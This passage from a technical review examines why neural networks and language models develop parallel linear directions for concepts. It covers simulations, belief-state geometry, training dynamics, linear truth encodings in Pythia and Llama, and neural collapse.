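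They then measure the average cosine between directions for the same concept among tokens, among contexts, and between tokens and contexts. In Appendix E, they repeat the experiment with the Adam optimiser, with fewer kinds of context, and with some combinations of concept values missing from the data.

| Setting | Concepts | Among tokens | Among contexts | Tokens with contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
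| Full data | 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| Full data | 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Full data | 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Full data, Adam | 3 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| Full data, Adam | 7 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| At most 50 masks | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| At most 100 masks | 10 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Missing combinations | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Missing combinations | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

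With full data and stochastic gradient descent, the average cosines all lie between about 0.97 and 0.997. Random directions in seven dimensions would average zero. The cosines also rise quickly as the loss falls, so training produces the alignment. Ten concepts allow 1,024 different masks, and 50 of them were enough for a score of 0.974 among tokens. Using vectors with fewer dimensions than concepts also made little difference.

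### Why log-odds cannot be the only cause

In a random graph, most concepts depend on others, so a concept's log-odds usually vary across the contexts that leave it open. Suppose that 30% of royals and 70% of ordinary people are male. In a context that hides both royalty and gender, the log-odds of "king" to "queen" are ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, and those of "man" to "woman" are about +0.85. In a model with the right probabilities, the vector for this context must have a negative dot product with the gender direction for royals and a positive one with the gender direction for ordinary people, so the two directions can't be exactly parallel.

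The directions can still be nearly parallel. For example, if the context vector is (0, 1) and the two gender directions are (10, −0.85) and (10, 0.85), both dot products with the context vector are correct and the cosine between the directions is 0.99. If the first coordinates were 1 instead of 10, the cosine would be 0.16. Contexts that show gender make the first coordinates large. In those contexts the wrong word has a probability of zero, so training keeps lengthening the direction that separates the two words.

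Equal log-odds alone give no reason to expect linearity scores this high on random graphs. The weaker theorem for dependent concepts does little to explain the scores either. It allows the directions of a concept with three dependencies to span up to eight dimensions, but the models trained on full data have only three to seven. Directions for different concepts were also nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts were connected in the graph, although the orthogonality theorem covers only unconnected concepts.

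The evidence against log-odds matching has two limits. Jiang and colleagues average over concepts and graphs, so their figures do not show whether independent concepts scored higher than dependent ones. They also draw the probabilities from between 0.3 and 0.7, which keeps the dependencies mild. In the example above, probabilities of 1% and 99% would change the two dot products to −4.6 and +4.6, and the cosine would fall from 0.99 to 0.65 if the first number stayed at 10. Real text contains many dependencies of that strength, such as the one between "pregnant" and "she". The simulations show that equal log-odds are unnecessary when the violations are small, but not how much linearity would remain if they were large.

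### What the simulations leave open

The high scores on random graphs led Jiang and colleagues to the gradient-descent account, so those scores cannot also count as a test of it. A better test would remove the zero probabilities that the account relies on. No run did this, since in every setting a context that shows "male" gives all female tokens zero probability.

A simulation could easily remove the zero probabilities. If each visible value were wrong one time in ten, seeing "male" would multiply the odds of male over female tokens by nine, shifting the log-odds by ln 9, or about 2.2. The separating direction would then not need to grow without limit. Under the gradient-descent account, the directions for dependent concepts should be less parallel, and the cosines should stop rising once the model had matched the probabilities.

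By contrast, the runs with missing combinations added zeros. The average cosine among contexts fell to 0.551 with twelve concepts, while the average among tokens stayed near 0.9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may have needed more training, because the number of vectors grows exponentially with the number of concepts, or that the new zeros may have disturbed the alignment. The second explanation is plausible because a context can now rule out a value that it does not mention. If "queen" never occurs, every context that shows "royal" also determines gender. Changing one value in a context may then change which values are possible for several other concepts, so the two contexts no longer differ in only one concept. A run with the same combinations and much longer training could distinguish between the two explanations.

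This matters for the gradient-descent account because it shows that more zeros do not always mean more linearity. The zeros have to fall in the same contexts for every pair of tokens that differ in the concept, and whether they do depends on the data.

The lookup tables also limit the conclusions. A real network computes its context vectors from shared weights and has to generalise to sentences it has never seen, but in the simulations every context has its own free vector. This usefully rules out the structure of the input and the hidden layers as causes, but the results can't explain linear structure in hidden layers. The linear-reader account remains possible because the softmax output still reads the context vectors through dot products. The data-geometry account also remains possible because the concepts determine which tokens can follow which contexts.

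The concepts are also binary by construction, and with full data every combination of values has exactly one token. The simulations show that a model can arrange such concepts linearly when they exist, but a real vocabulary might not consist of binary concepts.

Adam gave somewhat lower scores in most settings, which suggests that the choice of optimiser has some effect, although the learning rate also differed. Both optimisers follow the gradient, so comparing them cannot show whether gradient descent itself makes the directions parallel. Testing that would require reaching an equally low loss by a different method, such as solving for the vectors directly, and checking whether the directions were still parallel.

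### The check on LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether directions among contexts align with directions among tokens in LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They took 150 random samples from translated books for each of four language pairs (French–Spanish, French–German, English–French and German–Spanish), discarding very short and very long sentences. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the vectors of sentences and their translations. They then compared this average with token directions for 27 concepts, including grammatical ones, such as singular to plural, and the language pairs themselves, such as French to Spanish ("année" to "año").

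The French–Spanish result from the previous section also held for the other three language pairs. Each context direction aligned better with its matching token direction than with unrelated concepts, and related language pairs also scored fairly high. But the four results are not independent, because French appears in three of the pairs. The comparison also uses absolute values, so a direction pointing the wrong way would count as a match, even though the theory predicts the sign.

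A second test used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words and require knowledge of the world to interpret. For example, in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak", "he" refers to the man, but replacing "weak" with "heavy" makes it refer to the son. Jiang and colleagues compared the change in the context vector with the difference between the vectors of the swapped words. The cosine averaged 0.042 for matching pairs (maximum 0.161) and 0.011 for non-matching pairs (maximum 0.081).

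Cosine similarities between random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so an average of 0.042 is probably not chance. It is still far below the 0.97 to 0.99 in the full-data simulations with stochastic gradient descent. The swapped word is also near the end of the context, and text often repeats or elaborates on a recent word. This alone could produce a small alignment.

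Comparing the Winograd contexts with the 27 token concepts gave higher maxima. The best match, at 0.311, paired the male–female direction with two contexts ending in "woman" and "baby". Jiang and colleagues find this reasonable because all four words describe attributes of a person, but they gave this explanation after the result, and it is loose enough to fit many others. The next two matches are more convincing because they link "wide" and "narrow", and "short" and "tall", to the small-to-big direction.

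The higher cosines for matching concepts only weakly support the gradient-descent account, because only the size of the cosine is specific to that account. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between LLaMA-2 and the simulations to the complexity of natural language and to abstract concepts that may need more than one dimension. Both explanations are reasonable, but neither determines how large the gap should be, so almost any positive cosine would have looked like a success. The test would have been harder to pass if they had predicted which concepts align best, for instance those that the context determines with near certainty.

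### Geometry calculated from a hidden process

In other experiments, researchers trained transformers on sequences generated by hidden Markov processes whose hidden states they knew. Such a process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Someone who knows its rules but sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. Researchers call these probabilities a belief state.

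The most common example is Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. It then emits the token that belongs to its state 85% of the time, and each of the other two 7.5% of the time. Before any token appears, the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After a second A it is about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), but after A and then B it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

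The three numbers in each belief state add up to 1, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty that the process is in a particular state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal that depends only on the process.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer with 64 dimensions to predict the next token of Mess3. They then used linear regression to fit an affine map from the last layer's activations to the calculated belief states. The mapped activations closely resembled the fractal. The resemblance emerged gradually during training, and it held when they fitted the map to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which sequence, the fitted map sent every activation to the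 centre of the triangle. A context of up to ten tokens allows nearly 90,000 sequences, so a map from 64 dimensions could not have fitted the pattern by accident.

They repeated the experiment on a process in which two random bits precede a third that is 1 only if the two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. The regression failed on each layer's activations alone but succeeded on those of all layers joined together. The distances between the recovered belief states matched the calculated distances well, with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. But joining four layers of 64 dimensions gives 256 dimensions, enough for an affine map to send 36 well-separated clusters to almost any arrangement of points. This result is therefore good evidence that the network distinguishes the belief states,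 but weaker evidence that it arranges them in the predicted geometry.

### Whether the theory predicted linearity

The theory behind these experiments predicts which belief states a network has to distinguish and how they lie relative to one another. It does not predict that they can be recovered by an affine map, which is how the experiments measure them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 paper. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, and they call it a "non-trivial empirical finding" that training does produce a linear representation.

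One reason to expect a linear representation of the belief state is that the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of it, which makes a linear readout convenient. But because of the softmax, the last layer has to supply the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, which are not linear in the belief state. The theorem of Liu and colleagues also concerns log-probabilities, in their case of concepts, but it assumes that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts, which is untrue of Mess3.

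Mess3 is poorly suited to testing whether the last layer is linear in probabilities or in their logarithms. Even when the hidden state is known, its token has a probability of only 77%, against 11% for each of the others, so the log-odds between two tokens stay between about −1.9 and 1.9. If the log-odds are spread evenly over that range, a straight line explains more than 99% of the variation in probability. A last layer that was linear in the logarithms could therefore produce nearly the same picture. A process with almost certain hidden states would distinguish the two forms, because a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 is tiny but adds 4.6 to the log-odds.

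Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, put the geometric prediction to a stricter test. They used sequences that can be generated by a process with the mathematics of a single quantum bit, but not by any hidden Markov process with a finite number of states. The sequences are ordinary data, and the networks run on ordinary computers. The belief states of this smaller, quantum description lie in a disc rather than a triangle. They also used a process that needs an even more general description.

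For each process, the researchers compared the regression error for the smallest exact description with the errors for a classical approximation based on the last three tokens and for untrained networks. They report that trained transformers and recurrent networks matched the smallest description, while untrained ones had high errors. A different arrangement of the activations could have refuted the prediction. But the experiment again used an affine map to relate the activations to the belief states, so it tests which geometry a network learns and assumes that the geometry is linear.

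### An intermediate step derived from attention

Regression tests for a pattern that the researcher supplies, and can find it even when it accounts for little of the variation in the activations. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) instead used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most without using the belief states. In one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3, the main components of the final activations resembled the calculated belief states. This is stronger evidence than a good regression fit, because it shows that the pattern accounts for most of the variation.

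Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal after attention but before the rest of the layer. Correct belief updating is recursive, since the effect of each token depends on what came before, whereas attention adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. They derived the best belief update that such a sum allows. In Mess3, the contribution of a token n steps back shrinks in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. If x is 0.15, the weights for tokens one, two and three steps back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17.

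The derivation assumes a linear map from the activations to the triangle. They adopted that assumption after noticing that the attention weights decayed in this way, so the decay is not a new prediction. Its other consequences are better tests. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative and the contributions must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head should fail and two should succeed. They observed both. The predicted pattern after attention was also close to the observed one when the tokens were moderately informative about the hidden state, but the match worsened as the tokens became more or less informative.

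This derivation explains how the architecture produces parallel directions at one point in the network. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance rather than on which tokens were present, so replacing an A with a B at a given position adds nearly the same vector to the weighted sum, whatever the other tokens are. The rest of the layer bends this arrangement into the final one.

### Separate factors or one joint state

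Unlike the experiments above, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used several concepts at once, so they could test whether the direction for one concept stays the same when another changes. They ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so that token 347, for example, might stand for one particular output from each process. The transformer received 432 different tokens of this kind, with nothing to indicate which outputs each one combined.

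They compared two ways to represent beliefs about the five processes. A joint representation stores a probability for every combination of hidden states, and a factored one stores the beliefs about each process separately. In an example with two binary concepts, p is the probability of "male" and q is the probability of "royal". The factored representation is (p, q), so raising p from 0 to 1 always adds (1, 0), and the parallelism score is 1. The joint representation lists the probabilities of male royals, male commoners, female royals and female commoners. Raising p from 0 to 1 adds (1, 0, −1, 0) if the person is certainly royal and (0, 1, 0, −1) if the person is certainly a commoner. These directions are at right angles, so the score is 0. A linear probe can read p from either representation, because p is the sum of the first two joint probabilities.

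A probe therefore cannot distinguish a joint representation from a factored one, but counting the dimensions in which the activations vary can. Each of the five processes has three latent dimensions, so a joint representation varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the activations. The subspaces for the different processes had also become approximately orthogonal.

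The main model could not have passed the test for a joint representation, because it had only 120 dimensions and capturing even 95% of the joint variation would have taken 135. Models with 480 dimensions provide stronger evidence, since they had enough dimensions for a joint representation and still tended to learn the factored form. A transformer trained on a chain of five processes, each dependent on those before it, also tended to learn the factored form. Results from recurrent networks fit this pattern only partly, since their variation spread over more dimensions as the networks grew wider.

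The researchers compared a linear arrangement with a specific non-linear rival, and the results favored the linear one. But the rival does not come from any of the four accounts, and the log-odds account would have predicted much the same result as the factored hypothesis. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five parts, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. A softmax model that matches these logarithms needs at most 12 dimensions at its last layer, close to the 11 that Shai and colleagues found.

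The input embeddings are harder for that account to explain, because the log-odds theorems cover only the last layer. They too had only about 12 dimensions that mattered, with separate parts for the five processes, and this structure was absent before training. Linear readers or the structure of the data could explain the factored input embeddings, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

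In a further test, the researchers made the factored form inaccurate by replacing each token, with probability ε, with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a token is genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and storing them separately loses information. At every noise level, the transformer's representation first reached about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed near 10 when ε was 0.2, but at higher levels it slowly expanded and the transformer's predictions improved.

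Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factored representations. The log-odds account can explain the later expansion, because with noise the logarithm is no longer a sum, but it can't explain the early compression. Under the data-geometry account, strong, simple patterns should form first. However, the early count of 10 dimensions is not conclusive, because even in the run without noise, the activations briefly occupied fewer dimensions than the factored form needs. Part of the early compression may therefore be a general feature of training that has little to do with separate concepts.

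## When linear directions form during training

The theorem behind the gradient-descent account describes only the limit of unlimited training, in which the parallelism score approaches 1. In real networks, the score often rises less steadily. Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, a common design for images, on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. Over 100 passes through the data, the score for shape went down as well as up and levelled off well below 1.

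Such time courses can separate accounts that agree about the trained network, because the four accounts predict different courses.

### Why the score can rise and then fall

Yang and colleagues solved the whole course of training for the two-layer linear network introduced earlier. In that network, the parallelism score depends on how large the interaction part of the average activations is relative to the shape part. Let a be the squared length of either part in the hidden layer, in units set by the loss's penalty on large output weights. During training it grows at the rate

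da/dt = c·a/(1 + a)²

where c is proportional to the squared length of the part in the inputs multiplied by its squared length in the targets.

While a is far below 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the part grows exponentially. Growth slows once the output layer can use the part well. The network fails to predict a fraction 1/(1 + a) of the corresponding part of the targets, so as a increases, this error shrinks and further growth helps less. Eventually, a grows only with the square root of time.

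Suppose the inputs contain as much interaction as shape (νₓ = 1) and the targets contain a quarter as much interaction as shape (ν_y = 0.25). Then c is four times as large for shape as for interaction. Both parts grow exponentially at first, so the gap between them widens rapidly and the score moves towards 1. Later, both parts grow with the square root of ct, and the interaction part partly catches up, until its squared length is √0.25, or half, that of the shape part. The final score is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3.

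Yang and colleagues prove that the score overshoots in this way whenever it starts below its final value and νₓν_y is less than 1. How far it overshoots depends on the size of the initial weights. The table below gives the solution to their equations for the example above, with shape and interaction starting at the same size, so the score starts at 0. One unit of time is how long a very small shape part takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7).

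| Starting value of a | Peak score | Score first exceeds 0.95 | Score falls below 0.95 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | never | – | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | never | – | 0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.996 | after 4.9 units | after 29 units | 0.33 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | above 0.999 | after 4.9 units | after 88 units | 0.33 |

Smaller starting weights raise the peak because they prolong the exponential phase, in which the shape part grows faster than the interaction part. They barely affect how soon the score reaches 0.95, because the ratio of the two parts changes equally fast at any scale during exponential growth. But a smaller interaction part takes longer to become large enough to matter, so the score stays high for longer. In this example, each tenfold reduction in the starting value adds about ten units of time.

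As the initial weights shrink towards zero, the peak approaches 1 and the time spent near it grows without limit. With small enough initial weights, perfect parallelism would therefore look permanent in a training run of any length. Yang and colleagues also simulated linear networks for which the formula gives a final score of 0.70. In the run with the smallest initial weights, the score stayed near 1 for a long time.

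The peak score is high partly because the network has not yet learned its whole task. In the run that starts at 0.01, when the score peaks, the network predicts about 53% of the shape part of the targets but only 6% of the interaction part. The shape directions become less parallel as the network learns the rest of the task.

The final score depends only on the inputs and targets, which supports the data-geometry account. But the path to that score also depends on gradient descent and the initial weights, and a real training run may end while the score is still far from its final value.

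Yang and colleagues also compared their idealised network, whose output layer is always optimal, with an ordinarily trained network, in which both layers learn at the same speed. They report that the main qualitative behaviour is the same in both.

### The test on images

Yang and colleagues tested whether the predictions hold outside linear networks by training small ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers. The images came from 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple objects in a room. The team used 1,000 images each of red cubes, blue cubes, red spheres and blue spheres, with random object sizes, viewing angles, and floor and wall colours. The targets encoded shape and colour, plus a small interaction part (ν_y = 0.01).

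Researchers trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each of four initial weight variances, from 0.03 to 30, for 50 passes through the data. The highest score reached during training was lower in networks with larger initial weights, as the theory predicts. Predictions about depth also held in similar networks trained on 100 images per class.

This agreement is only qualitative, because the experiment tested just the direction of the effect. The formula's predicted value for the final score remains untested in these networks. Testing it would require measuring νₓ for the images and accounting for the non-linear layers, which the formula leaves out.

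The result also does not clearly separate the accounts. In the earlier example for the gradient-descent account, the gender directions started at (0, 3) and (0, −3) and became parallel only when a shared component grew larger than these starting values. Larger starting values would have delayed this, so after a fixed amount of training, that account could also predict lower scores for larger initial weights. The highest score in a run also does not show whether the score later fell. Training the same networks for much longer would be a better test. If the formula's logic applies to these networks, their scores should rise or fall to the same value, whatever their initial weights.

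One convolutional network's score fell as well as rose, which is more consistent with the theory than with a steady approach to 1. But Yang and colleagues present that curve as motivation for their theory, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

### Truth becomes linear after the facts are memorised

Some linear structure forms only after a network predicts most of its data well. The encoding of truth is a much-studied example. In many language models, a single linear boundary separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones, even when the statements concern unrelated subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a small setting in which they could watch this separation form.

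Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. For example, a sequence might state the capital of France and then Churchill's nationality. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ; otherwise, both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, the second is therefore probably wrong too. The main experiment used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a ρ of 0.99. The network was a transformer with one attention layer and no feedforward layer.

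Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1, even when the first statement was false. A linear probe could not yet distinguish true sequences from false ones. It abruptly became able to after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the network began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first statement was false.

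The loss explains why there was still something to learn. With these settings, the best possible loss on the last token is about 0.118 for a model that knows every fact but ignores whether the first statement was true. A model that uses this information can reach 0.062. With many attributes, the saving approaches

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

which is 0.056 when ρ is 0.99, 0.008 when it is 0.999, and zero when every statement is true. Ravfogel and colleagues observed a matching pattern. The higher ρ was, the later truth became linearly separable, and at exactly 1 it never did. The number of false examples falls along with the saving, however, so these runs can't show which of the two causes the delay.

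A simplified version of the network complicates this explanation. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the attention weights to be uniform and gave each token its own dimension, truth became linearly separable even when the training data contained only true sequences. Tracking truth could not improve predictions on such data, so the separation must have been a by-product of how the network stored the facts. With trainable attention, a network that saw only true sequences learned to ignore the first statement, so its activations contained no information about whether that statement was true.

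### How the truth boundary arises

In the simplified network, attention adds a contribution from the first subject to one from the first attribute. After training, the two contributions largely cancel if the attribute is correct, so a true statement leaves a shorter vector than a false one. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length.

A small example shows why normalisation makes truth linearly separable. Suppose true statements produce the vector (1, 0, 0), while false ones produce (1, 2, 0), (1, −2, 0), (1, 0, 2) or (1, 0, −2). The average of the four false vectors is the true one, so no linear rule can separate them. Rescaling each vector to length 1 keeps the first number at 1 for true statements but reduces it to about 0.45 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their simplified network needs the normalisation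 step for linear separation. In the fully trained one-layer network, probes also failed before this step and succeeded after it.

The same step makes the network more confident after a true statement. The vector is shorter after such a statement, so rescaling enlarges the part that predicts the next attribute. This reduces the loss without any later layer reading a truth direction. The linear-reader account fits the timing, since the probe began to succeed when the network began to use the information, but not the mechanism, in which the linear boundary is a side effect of normalisation.

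The data-geometry account fits the late appearance of the boundary better, because the network first learned the associations that hold in 99% of sequences and later the pattern that distinguishes the remaining 1%. The delay is not evidence for the gradient-descent account, which predicts that directions keep improving after the predictions are right. After memorisation, the predictions for false sequences were still wrong, and correcting them would reduce the loss by a definite amount.

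Ravfogel and colleagues measured how well a probe separates true from false sequences. This is a weaker property than having parallel truth directions, so the results don't show that the directions are parallel. In the example above, after rescaling, the differences between the true vector and the two false vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.28, although one threshold classifies every vector correctly.

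### The same sequence in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. They paired statements so that both were true or both were false, and trained transformers with feedforward layers on one kind of fact at a time. The two phases appeared again, and by the end of training, a probe on the last layer could separate true from false almost perfectly.

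Whether this happens in ordinary language models depends partly on whether false statements cluster in real text. To check, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. But this is indirect evidence at best, because the label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, and such a report can be true, as when a reporter correctly writes that a meeting did not take place.

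More direct evidence shows that false statements affect a trained model's later predictions. In Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, the correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between true and false activations at one layer tended to raise the probability of the correct completion. These results suggest that the model uses information about truth, but they do not show when that information became linear.

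Ravfogel and colleagues tested training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model groups of four factual statements and measured how often it completed the last one correctly after true or false context. They also trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of context. The probe score in the table is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty gap is how much the entropy of the model's prediction rises when the context is false.

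| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Uncertainty gap | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

In Pythia, the two phases overlap. The probe score had made most of its gains by step 20,000, when the model still got a third of the facts wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing throughout training. Some facts could then be in the second phase while others are still in the first, and an average over facts would hide the sequence. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require tracking individual facts.

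The measurements are also noisy, so small changes between checkpoints mean little. The probe scored 0.383 before training, well below chance, and dropped from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000 before recovering. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth boundary in Pythia, where the boundary emerges gradually over many layers. The order of events in the small network therefore applies only loosely to Pythia, and its mechanism may not apply at all.

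### Semantic structure that appears and then fades

Further training can also remove parallel directions. In a long text, almost every context is unique, so the training data contain only one next token for it. Theory and experiments on classification predict that when each input has only one label and all labels are equally common, training ends in "neural collapse", where inputs with the same label get the same representation and the representations of different labels are equally far apart. A red circle would then be no closer to a red square than to a blue square. Four equally distant points have a parallelism score of 0, because the direction from red circle to red square is at right angles to the direction from blue circle to blue square.

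Language models learn representations in which similar contexts lie close together. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) looks for an explanation in the course of training. In its simplest artificial language, each input consists of an arbitrary identification number, a colour word and a shape word, and the network has to predict a single label for the combination. For example, "768 dark-red small-circle" has the label "red circle". There are two colours and four shapes, each with three variants. Inputs name only the variants, so the network never sees the general category "red" as an input. The eight labels are separate tokens with nothing in common.

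They trained transformers of several sizes on 800 such inputs for 10,000 passes. At regular intervals, they computed the similarity between the last-layer representations of every pair of inputs and compared the results with two templates. In the semantic template, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (0, 1 or 2). In the collapse template, it is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. A network that matched the semantic template exactly would have a parallelism score of 1, and one that matched the collapse template would score 0.

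Early in training, the representations resembled the semantic template, with correlations close to 1 in some models. Later, this resemblance weakened and the representations moved towards the collapse template. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so the semantic structure did not arise from a lack of dimensions.

The size of the drop needs careful interpretation because the two templates are similar. Both give the highest similarity to inputs with the same label, and their correlation for this language is 0.71, so even a completely collapsed network would correlate at 0.71 with the semantic template. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison without pairs that share a label and confirmed that the early structure also relates inputs with different labels.

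In two more complex languages, the semantic structure again appeared early and then weakened, but some of it remained after 10,000 passes. In one language, the categories of a sentence's subject and verb determine its object, and some categories are much more common than others. In the other, the relevant word depends on the grammatical tree. Narrow models kept more of the semantic structure in the tree-based language. The label-based geometry was generally strongest in layers near the output, and semantic structure could survive in earlier layers.

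### Why it appears and why it fades

Each context has only one label here, but individual words occur with several. "Dark red" occurs with four labels (red circle, red square, red triangle and red star), and so does "light red". The network can learn from these shared labels that the words are alike, even though contexts with different labels never share a next token. The data-geometry account can therefore explain the early phase, because word statistics are enough to group inputs by colour and shape.

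Zhao and colleagues reproduced both phases in a much simpler model, which adds up a vector for each input word and rescales the sum to length 1. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the initial weights, the first step of gradient descent pushes the representations towards the semantic template. They also proved that the representations collapse if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Without the rescaling, the model kept its semantic geometry until the end of training.

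That last result is consistent with the formula of Yang and colleagues, although the formula assumes a squared-error loss. Because colour and shape are given as separate words, the inputs contain almost no interaction between them, and νₓ is close to 0. For a linear network, the formula then gives a final score close to 1, even if the targets for different combinations are unrelated. The later collapse seems to depend on a non-linear step such as the rescaling.

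The fading counts against any broad claim that gradient descent on cross-entropy produces parallel directions, because these networks were trained with that loss and long training made their geometry less parallel. The fading does not contradict the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which requires different pairs of tokens to share the same contexts. In this language they do not, since "red circle" and "red square" occur after red inputs and the corresponding blue pair occurs after blue ones. The log-odds account does not apply here, because its theorem concerns contexts that leave a concept undetermined, and every context in this language determines both colour and shape.

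The implications for large language models are less clear, because they are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, rather than 10,000 times. Short contexts also recur with different next tokens, which gives the model another source of semantic structure. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a model trained only on new text would ever leave the early phase.

### What a single checkpoint can miss

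A network can have the same parallelism score at very different stages of training. In the earlier example with a starting value of 0.01, the score rises past 0.5 after 1.5 units of time and falls back below it after 64. The network predicts about 4% of the shape part of its targets at the first crossing and about 90% at the second. Someone who measured only the score could not tell whether more training would raise or lower it.

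The drop in the score matters for anyone who relies on a probe. Suppose the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle is four times the spread of the activations. By the error formula introduced earlier, a shape probe trained on red objects would misclassify about 4% of blue ones at the peak score of 0.90 and about 25% at the final score of 1/3.

Even a long training run may not distinguish a theory that predicts perfect parallelism from one that predicts an eventual decline to 1/3. In this example, the score peaks after 7.6 units of time but takes about 1,500 to come within 0.02 of its final value. With smaller initial weights, the score could still be near 1 at the last checkpoint, which is consistent with both theories.

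## Changing the training objective and the tasks

The log-odds and gradient-descent accounts both assume a model that converts scores into probabilities with a softmax and is trained with a cross-entropy loss. If parallel directions also form in networks that don't output probabilities, neither the softmax nor the cross-entropy loss is necessary to produce them.

### Parallel directions under squared error

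Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) prove in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* that abstract representations form in a network with one hidden layer. Each training example has a label of +1 or −1 for each concept. A picture of the digit 3, for instance, has one label for odd or even and another for small or large. The network outputs one number per concept, and its loss is the squared error plus a small penalty on the squares of its weights and biases. In every solution with the lowest possible loss, the parallelism score in the hidden layer is exactly 1.

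The labels must be the concepts themselves rather than more complicated functions of them, and all combinations of concept values must be equally common. The hidden layer needs at least two units per concept. The inputs for different combinations must be unrelated to one another or arranged more like the labels than unrelated inputs would be. The number of concepts does not matter, and similar results hold for two broad families of activation functions. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues show only that the parallel arrangement is a strict local minimum, so a better solution could exist.

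The case of unrelated inputs is more surprising, because the inputs themselves have a parallelism score of 0. Suppose each of the four coloured shapes has its own input unit, and the hidden layer has four ReLU units. In one code, each hidden unit responds to a single coloured shape. In another, the four units respond to squares, circles, red things and blue things. A linear readout of either code gives both labels without error, but the first code has a parallelism score of 0 and the second has a score of 1. Fitting the labels exactly requires a sum of squared weights and biases of at least about 10.1 with the first code and 8.8 with the second. Without the penalty on this sum, both codes would have the same loss.

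The theorem describes the lowest point of the loss, however training reaches it, so parallel directions don't require gradient descent or the zero probabilities that make weights grow without limit in Jiang and colleagues' proof. Both arguments still select solutions with small weights. The theorem relies on an explicit penalty, while Jiang and colleagues' proof relies on gradient descent favouring the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest weights for a given separation.

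Wang and colleagues' simulations matched their formula for the similarities between hidden vectors, and the score rose to nearly 1 as the training error fell to zero. The high score was not a new prediction. Johnston and Fusi, in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had already found such representations in feedforward networks trained with supervised learning and with reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards.

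### One label per concept or one per combination

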